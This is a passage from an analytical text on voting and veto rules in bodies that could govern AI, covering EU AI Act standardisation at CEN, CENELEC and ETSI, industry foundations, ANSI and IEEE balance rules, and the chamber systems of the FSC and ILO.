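Who benefits from the power to block depends on whether a cap already exists. The United States can veto a new cap, but once one is in place, the United States needs the votes of 106 other states to loosen it, and countries without data centres can refuse. American negotiators would notice this before signing and might ask for a cap that expires on a fixed date, or for a lower voting threshold for raising the cap than for reducing it.

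### The deadlock objection

If the United States alone, China alone or 87 other states together can block a compute body, it may never act. Deadlock is especially dangerous for such a body because an unchanged FLOP limit restricts less each year as algorithms improve.

The Seabed Authority is a discouraging example, but its deadlock is a failure of consensus, since the chambers have no part in adopting mining rules. It issued its first exploration contracts in 2001 and still has no rules for commercial mining. When the Council finished a line-by-line reading of 107 draft regulations in July 2025, Bottollier-Depois (2025) reported in *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure* that it was still far from a final text. A year later it was still negotiating, and 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause. Companies have been spending less on exploration than they had planned,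 and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that they blame the missing rules. Letting the Council decide by two thirds, with the chambers as a safeguard, would make deadlock less likely.

Defenders of chambers can reply that the states that would gain a veto can mostly block rules already. A state that controls most of the chips can frustrate a cap with or without a treaty veto, and a formal veto at least makes it object in the meeting, where the others can bargain with it. The Montreal Protocol supports this reply. Developed and developing countries could each have blocked every change to its limits, yet members tightened them repeatedly from 1990 onwards and have phased out nearly all of the chemicals it first covered. But companies had found affordable substitutes for many of those chemicals, whereas a large training run has no obvious substitute. Donors also paid much of the cost in poorer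 countries.

A treaty can also set what happens if its members fail to agree, and the 1994 seabed agreement does this for mining rules as well as for individual plans. Once a state whose company wants to mine requests the rules, the Council has two years to adopt them. If it misses the deadline, it must still consider the company's application under whatever principles are already in force. Nauru made the request in 2021, and the Council missed the July 2023 deadline. No company has yet applied to the Authority for permission to mine commercially, and The Metals Company has instead sought permission from the US government.

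The deadline probably failed because the fallback was unattractive to nearly everyone, including investors, who would have had to finance a mine without settled rules. A better fallback for a compute treaty, modeled on the International Energy Agency's emergency measures, would automatically lower the limit in a deadlock. The United States would probably refuse this unless the reductions were small and known in advance.

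## Weighted national votes on Europe's AI standards

Weighted votes already help determine what AI companies must do in Europe. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. National standards bodies adopt these standards by a double majority of members and population, using the same required percentages as the Council of the European Union.

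The process began in May 2023, when the European Commission asked two private associations to write standards for the AI Act. These were CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. Experts in their joint AI committee, JTC 21, write the drafts, and the associations' national member bodies vote on them. If the Commission is satisfied, it can cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a *harmonised standard*. A company that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't.

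Companies may ignore a harmonised standard, but they must then prove in another way that they comply with the law. They must also have an outside body assess some biometric systems, which companies that apply the harmonised standards in full may assess themselves. In 2016 the European Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute over building materials, that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. Losing a vote on a harmonised standard therefore matters more than losing a vote on an ordinary ISO/IEC standard, though much less than losing a vote on a compute cap.

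### How CEN and CENELEC count votes

Under the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), a draft standard normally goes through two ballots. The first, the enquiry, lasts 12 weeks and combines a vote with public comments. The second, the formal vote, lasts eight weeks and covers the final text. In CEN, a draft passes if at least 55 percent of the members voting are in favour and their countries have at least 65 percent of the combined population of the countries voting. Abstentions count for neither side.

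CENELEC requires a simple majority of the members voting and 71 percent of their weighted votes. The weights run from 29 for the largest countries to 3 for Iceland and Malta. JTC 21 belongs to both CEN and CENELEC, but its drafts have gone to CEN's members for a vote, so the drafts fall under CEN's rule.

CEN and CENELEC both took their voting weights from the Council of the European Union, which probably saved them a long argument over what to measure. In 2001 the largest members of CENELEC had ten votes each and Luxembourg had two, as in the Council at the time. Both organisations later adopted the weights in the Treaty of Nice. CENELEC still uses them, although the Council no longer does. CEN has replaced them with population figures from the World Bank.

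CEN has 34 members, from the 27 EU countries, Norway, Iceland, Britain, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. When the Commission has requested a standard, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A standard that passes the EEA count is adopted even if it fails the other. If a standard passes only the count of all members, CEN's Technical Board discusses it, and if the board cannot reach consensus, its EEA members decide by weighted vote.

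A standard that the Commission has not requested needs to pass only one of the two counts. Suppose Germany, Italy and the Netherlands oppose a draft that every other country supports. Those three have 25.5 percent of the population of all 34 countries, so an ordinary standard would pass. But they have 35.2 percent of the EEA's population, so a standard for the AI Act would be held up and could then fail.

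The double count also affects who has to adopt a standard. If a standard passes both counts, every national body must publish it and withdraw any conflicting standard, even if it voted against. Britain's standards body could therefore have to publish an AI standard that it opposed, written for a law that does not apply in Britain. If the standard passes only the EEA count, the five members outside the EEA have to adopt it only if they voted for it.

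### Who can block an AI standard

The 29 EEA members have a combined population of about 456 million, so if all of them vote, opponents representing more than 160 million people can block a standard. The table compares this with CENELEC's rule, under which the same members have 333 votes and 97 votes against a standard are enough to block it.

| Members voting against | Share of EEA population | Can they block under CEN's rule? | CENELEC votes | Can they block under CENELEC's rule? |
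|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | 33.3% | No | 58 | No |
| France, Spain and Poland | 33.7% | No | 83 | No |
| Germany, Italy and the Netherlands | 35.2% | Yes | 71 | No |
| Germany, France and Austria | 35.3% | Yes | 68 | No |
| Germany, France and Italy | 46.3% | Yes | 87 | No |
| Germany, France, Italy and Sweden | 48.6% | Yes | 97 | Yes |
| The 14 smallest members | 9.5% | Yes, by number | 75 | No |

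Replacing the Nice weights with population more than doubled Germany's share of the weighted votes, from 8.7 to 18.3 percent, while Poland's stayed at about 8 percent. Germany and France can now block a standard with only one more country the size of Austria, whereas no three countries could block one under the old weights.

CEN copied the Council's percentages but not its rule that blocking takes at least four countries, so the standards bodies of Germany, France and Italy could together block the standards that companies need to comply easily with the AI Act. Those bodies do not have to vote as their governments would. Most are private associations, and each decides its position after consulting companies and others in its own country.

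Abstentions can make blocking even easier because CEN, unlike the Council, leaves abstaining countries out of the calculation. If Spain abstained, Germany and France would together have 37.3 percent of the remaining population and could block a standard by themselves. A national body that abstains because it has no AI experts may therefore affect the result unintentionally.

### Votes by turnover at ETSI

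The EU also recognises a third standards organisation, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which counts votes very differently. Companies can join it directly, and it has more than 900 members from over 60 countries. A company with a larger turnover in the field pays a higher fee and has more votes. The reasoning is much like Intelsat's. Companies that sell phones and network equipment have to build what the standard describes, so those that sell the most have the most to lose from a bad standard.

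In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the Commission complained that this system gave corporate interests too much power. It said some multinationals had more votes than the bodies representing the full range of people affected. A corporate group can gain votes by joining through several subsidiaries. The Commission also worried about companies from outside Europe, particularly in technologies it considered strategic.

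The EU changed the law in December 2022 with *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (European Union, 2022), which has applied since 9 July 2023. Only national standards bodies may now accept or refuse a Commission request for standards, start the projects needed to fulfil it, or adopt, revise and withdraw the resulting standards, as Simeoni (2023) explained to CEN and CENELEC's members in *Measures to comply with new EU Reg. 2022/2480 amending EU Reg. 1025/2012*. CEN and CENELEC introduced their systematic double count to comply, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*. At ETSI, companies lost their votes on these decisions but kept them on other work.

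ETSI could reasonably defend the companies' extra votes because national bodies already voted, with weights for each country, on whether to adopt its formal European standards. The extra votes mattered mainly when ETSI accepted requests and chose projects. A company could influence what ETSI worked on, but it could not get a harmonised standard adopted against the national bodies.

Industry's objections were broader. DIGITALEUROPE, in *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe’s standardisation system* (2024), describes European standards as the work of private organisations in partnership with public authorities. On this view, companies take part because they can influence the result, and a foreign company with good technology may take it elsewhere if it loses that influence. Bauer, Erixon and colleagues, in *In Support of Market-Driven Standards* (2023), argue that the EU's attempt to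 gain more control endangers a successful system. They describe the advantage of non-European multinationals as a belief behind the EU's strategy, and call the imbalance that the strategy was meant to correct "perceived".

The reform probably reduced the influence of large companies less than either side expected. Companies sit on the committees in which national bodies decide how to vote, and a multinational with subsidiaries in ten countries can send employees to ten of these committees. This influence is harder to measure than votes in ETSI, and harder to use because the company has to persuade the other members of each committee.

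Weighting votes by stake became controversial at ETSI when standards had legal effect. When companies are choosing a radio frequency or a plug, it is fairly easy to defend giving more votes to those that will make the most products, since everyone wants the products to work together. But when a standard helps determine whether a company has obeyed a safety law, the same weights give the most influence to the companies with the most to gain from a lenient standard. The Commission rejected ETSI's company votes only for standards it had requested to support EU law or policy, and accepted them for other work.

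The Commission's reform took power from members whose votes were weighted by turnover and left it with members whose votes were weighted largely by population, so the Commission did not object to unequal votes as such. But it was also trying to limit Chinese and American influence, and it might have tolerated turnover-based votes for longer if the largest companies had been European.

### The October 2025 shortcut

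The Commission sent its request for AI standards only to CEN and CENELEC, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed it, and the Commission set a new deadline when it revised the request that year. On 30 September 2025, their technical boards stopped JTC 21 from starting unrelated projects until the enquiries on the requested standards were over, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

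Two weeks later the boards also asked JTC 21 to let a small group of experts already active in the work finish six of the most delayed drafts. They decided that a draft could be published without a formal vote after a successful enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the end of 2026 as the target for having the standards ready.

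CEN's ordinary rules already let a committee skip the formal vote, but only if it has accepted no technical changes after the enquiry. Under the October decision, a committee that skipped the vote would deal with comments in the next version of the standard. The text might then be published with a serious mistake that a national body had found, and if the Commission cited it, companies could rely on it until the next version. A body with one important objection therefore has a reason to vote against a draft it would otherwise support, because a successful enquiry could end its chance of a correction before publication.

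MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) notes that several of the people involved opposed the move. According to the law firm CMS (2025), members of the technical committee warned that it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The critics' procedural case is strong, because standards bodies justify their private rule-making partly by their open process for reaching agreement. A small group chosen from people already active also tends to leave out anyone who could not afford to take part before.

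CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that the working groups would see each draft before the enquiry, and that the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders. These are real safeguards, but comments come late when a small group has already settled the structure of the text.

### The first standard and those still to come

The first draft to reach an enquiry covered quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the rules. The enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so CEN did not use the shortcut for this draft. The draft passed and became EN 18286.

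The Commission then cited the standard, with effect from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that follows EN 18286 is presumed to conform to Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. It must show separately that it meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data and human oversight.

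| Event | Date | Months after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Commission requests standards | May 2023 | 0 |
| Original deadline | April 2025 | 23 |
| Enquiry on EN 18286 opens | October 2025 | 29 |
| Formal vote closes | June 2026 | 37 |
| Citation takes effect | October 2026 | 41 |

The other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft that went to enquiry only in May 2026, three years after the request. In early December, EN 18286 was apparently still the only standard the Commission had cited for the AI Act.

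The delay in the standards has already changed the law. Duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late standards among the reasons compliance had become harder than expected. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, which should leave time to put the standards in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

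National standards bodies can therefore influence when a law applies as well as how companies comply with it. Three of them could vote down a standard, leaving governments to choose between enforcing the law without it and postponing the law again. But if suitable standards are not available, the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own *common specifications*, which also give a presumption of conformity. National governments vote on these in a committee that follows the Council's rule, so three large countries could not block them alone.

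### Why the standards were late

The weighted vote can explain only a small part of the delay. If CEN kept to its normal periods, the two ballots on EN 18286 took 20 of the roughly 160 weeks between the request and the end of the formal vote. No national body could vote on the draft for the first 29 months. Skipping the formal vote would have saved about two months and some preparation.

The expectation of a vote might have slowed the drafting, since experts who know that Germany and France can nearly block a standard have reason to keep negotiating until both are satisfied, though this effect is hard to measure. But equal votes would also have given the experts a reason to seek broad support, and nothing suggests that JTC 21's finished drafts were waiting for approval from one or two large countries.

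Consensus drafting is a more likely cause. Before a draft goes to enquiry, the committee's chair has to judge whether there is consensus or sustained opposition. If consensus is impossible, the committee can decide by a majority of its members, with one vote each, and record the opposition. The rules therefore did not force JTC 21 to wait for everyone to agree, but its experts were used to working that way. To save time, the technical boards put fewer people in charge of the late drafts and left the voting weights unchanged.

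Writing standards for AI caused difficulties that no voting rule would have removed. The European Commission requested the standards more than a year before the AI Act was final, so the experts began writing them for a law that was still changing. The Commission later had to revise its request to match the final text.

Existing international standards did not always fit either. ISO/IEC 23894, the guide to managing AI risks, follows a tradition that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage risks to its own objectives well while exposing job applicants to discrimination, so JTC 21 needed to write a risk management standard for the Act. Experts who usually specify cable strength or file formats also had to decide how companies should protect people's fundamental rights.

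The original deadline was probably unrealistic too. The Commission says a European standard takes six years to develop on average, and it wants to reduce that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. JTC 21 had less than two years. EN 18286 missed the deadline, but it was approved a little over three years after the request, roughly half the average time.

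### Participants without a vote

Consumer groups, trade unions and small firms can take part in drafting but have no vote. The EU recognises and helps to fund European organisations to represent them, including ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation and Small Business Standards (SBS). CEN and CENELEC let these partner organisations send observers to their Technical Boards and, with the boards' approval, to technical committees. If a partner taking part in a committee keeps opposing a draft when the members put it to a majority vote, the committee must record the opposition but can still send the draft to the enquiry.

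This voice can have some effect. ANEC's experts worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements to protect consumers, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). JTC 21 also has a task group on inclusiveness, which has run workshops and surveys and publishes a newsletter. But CEN and CENELEC have an interest in presenting the process as open, and their account does not identify any requirement that changed because of ANEC.

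These groups can also try to influence votes through the national bodies. A Danish union, for example, can join the Danish body's discussions and persuade it to oppose a draft. Doing this in every country that matters requires experts and time, which large companies are much more likely to have. A national body also casts its country's whole weight on one side. If consumer groups were in a minority on every national committee, all 29 bodies could vote in favour and the count would show no opposition.

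Outsiders may find it hard to learn what the committee is doing, because the internal regulations advise against giving working documents to anyone outside the bodies cooperating in the work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the committee's transparency and its mix of experts. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

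The Commission's October proposal to change the standardisation rules would strengthen the duties of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, universities and public authorities can take part. It would also give the public free access to standards that support EU law. The Brussels Times also reports that other standards organisations could contribute when the need is urgent or highly specialised. This could bring companies with direct votes back into preparing standards for EU law, less than four years after the EU restricted their votes at ETSI.

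## Company votes, interest categories and chambers in standards bodies

Companies already vote directly in many of the bodies that write technical specifications for AI. Most of these bodies offer membership in *paid tiers*, and the most expensive tier often includes a board seat. Older standards organisations more often use *balance rules*, which stop any one interest, such as manufacturers, from making up too much of the group that votes on a standard. A few organisations give each interest a fixed share of the votes, however many members it has.

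The choice can also affect votes between countries. The American vote in SC 42, for example, comes from a committee of INCITS, a US standards organisation whose members are mostly companies and have one vote each.

### What membership fees buy

The Agentic AI Foundation looks after open-source software for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded it in December 2025 as a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI systems to outside tools and data. By May 2026 the new foundation had 190 member organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026).

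The table compares its fees with those of two other bodies. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes specifications for attaching a secure record of origin and edits to an image or video. MLCommons develops tests that compare the speed and safety of AI systems.

| Body | Type of member | Yearly fee | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | Platinum, at most eight | $350,000 | One board seat each |
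| | Gold | $200,000 | An elected board seat, which they share |
| | Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | No board seat |
| | Associate (non-profits, universities, governments) | Free | No vote |
| C2PA | Steering, by invitation | $27,000 | One seat each on the committee that runs it |
| | General | $5,000 | Votes in working groups |
| | Contributor | Free | No vote when consensus fails |
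| MLCommons | Company with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | Votes, including for the board |
| | Company with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | Votes, including for the board |
| | Academic | Free | Votes, including for the board |
| | Non-profit or public body with 500 or more employees | Usually $90,000 | No vote |

These Agentic AI Foundation prices are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Other companies have to join both. C2PA's two paid levels also require Linux Foundation membership. MLCommons charges most paying members a joining fee equal to a year's dues.

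Eight companies hold all the Platinum places at the Agentic AI Foundation, so no newcomer can buy a guaranteed board seat. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) lists 18 companies that had just joined as Gold members, a tier that Shopify already represented on the board. At the listed fees, those 19 Gold members would together pay $3.8 million a year and have one seat, while the eight Platinum members would pay $2.8 million and have eight. Board seats therefore depend at least as much on being a founding member as on how much a company pays.

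The board decides on the budget, investments, recruitment and which new projects to accept, but each project controls its own technical direction, according to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). A Platinum member that wants to change the protocol has to persuade its maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into it. Fees still influence which technologies the foundation supports, because a technical committee with one representative from each Platinum member sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. Two of the protocol's creators at Anthropic were its lead maintainers when it joined the foundation and could overrule the other maintainers, so separating technical decisions from the board does not by itself make them independent of companies.

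C2PA separates them much less. Its charter, a template agreement from the Joint Development Foundation, lets working groups draft specifications but gives the Steering Committee final approval. The committee tries to reach consensus, and if it can't, three quarters of the members that have attended at least half of the last four meetings must agree. C2PA's *Membership* page lists 11 Steering members, among them Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC. If all 11 are eligible to vote, a decision needs nine votes, so any three members can block it. A General member can vote for a specification in a working group but has no say in whether C2PA publishes it.

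Paying for MLCommons membership doesn't always bring a vote, according to its *Get Involved* page. A government laboratory with 600 employees would normally pay five times as much as a start-up with 20, but only the start-up could vote. Academics join as individuals and get the benefits of membership, including the vote, after six months. Voting members elect the board and can stand for it. *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members* (Kanter, 2024) reports that a separate academic seat went to a Harvard researcher in the 2024 election. Companies on the US Commerce Department's restricted trade list can join MLCommons but can only take part in open projects. Huawei, which is on that list, is a Gold member of the Agentic AI Foundation, so a Chinese company's influence may depend on which American body it joins.

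The Frontier Model Forum is the most exclusive. To join, a company has to show that it can develop or deploy the most advanced AI models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models and managing severe risks, funds research, and runs an agreement under which members share information about threats. It does not write binding rules. The Forum's *Our mission* describes a board of member representatives that oversees an executive director, but neither document contains a voting rule. The rule may matter little, since the Forum depends on the voluntary cooperation of all six members.

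Paid membership tiers are easy to defend for software that anyone can copy. The companies that pay for an open-source project also do much of the work, and if they make bad decisions, others can take the code and develop their own version. The defence weakens once governments rely on the result, as they do with ETSI's standards, where votes are weighted by turnover. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, and C2PA's specification is one obvious way to do this. If regulators came to expect providers to use it, C2PA's Steering members could change what had in effect become a rule, while the publishers and the public who depend on the marks would have little say.

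### Balance rules at ANSI and the IEEE

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards but writes none itself. It requires each organisation to let anyone with a direct and material interest take part. The group that votes on a standard should include at least producers, users and people with a general interest. For a safety standard, no category should normally make up more than a third of the group, and for other standards none should have a majority. ANSI's example of a suitable test for consensus is that most of the group votes and at least two thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, are in favour.

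Suppose 30 people vote on a standard for AI in medical devices, which needs a two-thirds majority, or 20 votes, to pass. Because the standard concerns safety, producers can hold at most ten votes, so they need ten others to pass it. They cannot block it alone if the other 20 all vote for it. But if one of those 20 abstains, the standard gets 19 votes out of 29, or 65.5 percent, and fails. For a standard on file formats, producers could hold 15 of the 30 votes, which would let them block any proposal alone and pass one with only five others.

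A balance rule therefore depends on whether a standard counts as a safety standard, which is hard to judge for AI. A seemingly harmless format for describing training data can affect safety if a hospital uses it to decide whether a diagnostic system suits its patients. ANSI's rules also don't require anyone to test whether one interest dominated the process unless an affected party claims in writing that it did, and a patients' group that has never heard of the standard won't make that claim.

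The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose standards include one on the transparency of autonomous systems. It forms a separate group of voters for each standard. In most projects, they vote as individuals and declare their own interest category, and no category may dominate. At least 75 percent of the group must return a ballot, fewer than 30 percent of those ballots can be abstentions, and 75 percent of the remaining votes must be in favour. In a group of 100, if 75 people return ballots and 22 of them abstain, 40 of the remaining 53 votes are enough to approve a standard.

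Individual voting lets a company gain influence by sending more employees, because ten engineers with the same employer have ten votes. In June 2006 the IEEE suspended its 802.20 working group, which was writing a standard for mobile broadband, citing a lack of transparency and possible dominance. Rivals had accused Qualcomm of filling the group with employees and consultants. The IEEE later switched the group to one vote per company or other organisation. It approved the standard in 2008, but by then the industry was moving to other technologies, and hardly anyone used it.

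### Allied Tube and the packed meeting

A more famous attempt to pack a vote reached the US Supreme Court. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. Around 1980, a company called Indian Head wanted the code to permit its plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Steel conduit was the usual choice, and Allied Tube & Conduit was its largest American maker.

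An expert panel approved plastic conduit, but the association's members could still reject the proposal by a simple majority at their annual meeting. Allied Tube and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote no. Allied Tube's recruits included sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell recruits how to vote. Members rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had spent a little over $100,000, or about $435 per recruit.

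Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which concluded that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied Tube replied that American companies have a right to lobby for laws that hurt their competitors, and that persuading the association was much the same as lobbying because governments routinely adopted its code.

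The Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988). The association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result, and no electorate had given it authority to make law. A company could argue vigorously there for its own product, but antitrust law still applied if it packed the meeting with votes to keep out a rival. The court did not rule that a company always breaks the law by voting for its own interests.

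The threat of triple damages probably deters some companies from copying Allied Tube, but it protects competitors much better than it protects the public. Indian Head could show how many sales it had lost. If companies packed the vote on a fairness standard and a biased hiring system then rejected a job applicant, the applicant would have no lost sales to show and would have trouble using antitrust law at all. Indian Head's case also took eight years from the vote to the final judgment, and at the present rate several generations of AI models would come out in that time.

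The expert panel had approved the plastic conduit, so requiring balance on the panel would not have prevented its rejection. The process was vulnerable because anyone who paid to join could take part in the final vote. Microsoft's partners exploited a similar opening in the Swedish vote on Office Open XML. A balance rule for AI standards would have to cover every stage at which someone can reject a draft.

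### The three chambers of the Forest Stewardship Council

Packing a meeting with supporters is much less useful if each interest has a fixed share of the votes. Environmental groups, timber companies and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, a year after governments at the Rio summit failed to agree on a forest treaty. It sets standards for managing forests, and companies that pass an audit can put its label on wood and paper. The FSC has no chamber for national governments.

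Members join an economic, social or environmental chamber, and each chamber has a third of the votes. Half of each chamber's votes belong to members from the North, meaning rich countries, and half to members from the South. Organisations hold 90 percent of the votes in each of these six groups, and individuals share the rest. If a group contains n organisations, each of them therefore has

0.9 / (6 × n)

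of the total vote. One of 20 social organisations from the South would have 0.75 percent, while one of 150 companies from the North would have 0.1 percent. If 150 more companies joined, their side would gain nothing, and each would have half as many votes as before.

A motion at the general assembly needs more than half the votes in every chamber. This lets timber companies block a rule that would ruin them and environmental groups block one that would turn the label into advertising. Southern members can also block a motion if all of them in one chamber oppose it, since the North has exactly half of that chamber's votes.

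The founders at first gave economic interests only a quarter of the votes, because they feared that industry would take over, and put social and environmental members together in a chamber with the other three quarters. In 1996 the members divided the votes equally between three chambers. Industry had a better claim to more votes once the organisation needed companies to certify their forests, and the equal shares have lasted for three decades. The IMF has never transferred such a large share of votes in one step, though money and national prestige were not at stake in the same way in the forest body.

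Giving chambers equal votes has not kept every founder in the FSC. Greenpeace International let its membership lapse in 2018, though some of its national offices stayed. It said the FSC worked unevenly, and that where government was weak the label had become a tool for extracting timber. One of its main concerns was large areas of unbroken forest. Members had voted in 2014 to protect these, then argued for years over how to do it. Greenpeace thought the rules that passed made too little difference in practice, and no distribution of votes could have fixed that. Companies also pay the auditors who inspect them, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient whatever the assembly decides.

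Studies of how certification affects forests have had mixed results. In 2018, Allen Blackman and colleagues found that FSC certification had no significant effect on deforestation in Mexico. In 2024, Joeri Zwerts and colleagues reported in *Nature* that camera traps in Gabon and the Republic of the Congo recorded far more large mammals in certified logging areas than in comparable uncertified ones. Certification may limit hunting more than clearing, or it may work better in some countries. WWF and other large environmental groups have stayed in the FSC, so Greenpeace's departure is better evidence of a dispute over results than of a general loss of legitimacy.

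Timber interests also had alternatives to the FSC. The American paper industry's trade association started the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the mid-1990s, and European forest owners founded the scheme now called PEFC in 1999. PEFC has given more votes to national members whose countries cut more timber. Many small landowners found it cheaper and less demanding than the FSC. It now covers nearly 300 million hectares, compared with roughly 160 million for the FSC, and some forests are certified under both.

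The rivals limited how strict the FSC could be without losing companies, but they also copied it. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative later gave its board equal economic, social and environmental chambers. Campaigners complained that groups friendly to industry filled the social and environmental chambers, so the equal split did not prove that the board was independent. The FSC's own chambers gave critics a reason to trust its label. The FSC has kept its market position partly because retailers such as IKEA and Home Depot wanted that label, often after protests outside their shops, and this demand gave companies a reason to put up with the chambers.

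### Governments, employers and workers at the ILO

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions, gives companies and workers votes inside an organisation of states. Since 1919 each member country has sent four delegates to the ILO's annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes separately, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government.

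Adopting a treaty takes two thirds of the votes cast. If all 187 member countries sent full delegations and everyone voted, there would be 748 votes, and a treaty would need 499. Employers would have 187 votes, 63 short of the 250 needed to block it. Neither employers nor workers have a veto, whereas each of the FSC's chambers does. An adopted treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, which makes governments more willing to let non-governments vote on the text.

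The founders also guarded against some obvious ways to cheat. A government must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations in its country. If it names only one of the two, that delegate can speak but not vote, so a government cannot gain an advantage by leaving out the worker delegate. The government must also pay its delegates' travel expenses. A credentials committee hears complaints, and the conference can refuse to admit a delegate by a two-thirds vote.

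Deciding who was representative was still difficult. In 1921 the Dutch government agreed on a workers' delegate with three union federations, over the objection of a fourth that was larger than any of them. The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with the government in its first advisory opinion, in 1922, because the three federations together had more members than the fourth. Communist countries caused a deeper problem, since their workers' and employers' delegates were hardly independent of the state. The United States gave this as one reason for leaving the ILO in 1977, and returned in 1980.

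Consensus can give a group more power than its votes do. In 2012 employers and workers disagreed about whether an ILO treaty protects the right to strike, and they could not agree on which countries' violations to discuss, so the conference's compliance committee examined none of the usual individual cases that year. The ILO has kept its basic division of votes for over a century, through a world war and the Cold War. It helps that every country has employers and workers, and that both groups usually have organisations whose members can be counted.

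### Chambers for developers, deployers and affected groups

An AI standards body could borrow from both organisations. It could have one chamber for companies that develop AI models, one for organisations that deploy them, such as banks, hospitals and public agencies, and one for groups representing people affected by AI. Each chamber would have a third of the votes, and a standard would need a majority in all three.

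Sorting members into these chambers would be harder than in forestry. Amazon trains models, sells other companies' models and uses AI in its own warehouses. A hospital deploys AI but might also claim to represent its patients. The developers' chamber could use the Frontier Model Forum's definition, which counts a general-purpose model as frontier AI if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so the threshold rises as models improve. But a definition that strict would create a chamber of perhaps six to ten companies and leave out smaller developers, who would have to follow standards their largest competitors had approved.

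Someone also has to apply the definition. Voters at the IEEE choose their own category, which is simple but encourages them to choose whichever has room. C2PA's existing Steering members decide who may join, which would let insiders pick their critics. The bylaws of the OpenInfra Foundation, a body for open-source cloud software, protect insiders in another way. Its board can create a new class of members but cannot give that class a vote without amending the bylaws. The ILO's method looks best because an outside committee hears objections and a group has to show whom it represents. Unions could do this easily, but job applicants rejected by software have no organisation, so the committee would need to accept lawyers, researchers or charities working on their behalf and decide which are credible.

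A large company could still gain votes in several chambers. The next table gives the example of a developer that sells to companies that depend on it, funds some of the affected groups, and has a subsidiary that also builds models.

| Chamber | Members | Members likely to follow the company | Share of the chamber | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | 2 | 33% | 11.1% |
| Deployers | 100 | 10 | 10% | 3.3% |
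| Affected groups | 60 | 6 | 10% | 3.3% |
| Total | 166 | 18 | | 17.8% |

With only its own seat, the company would have 5.6 percent of the votes. The extra seats triple that share, but the subsidiary adds more power than the increase suggests. The company and its subsidiary would need only one other developer to block a standard, because the remaining three votes out of six are not a majority.

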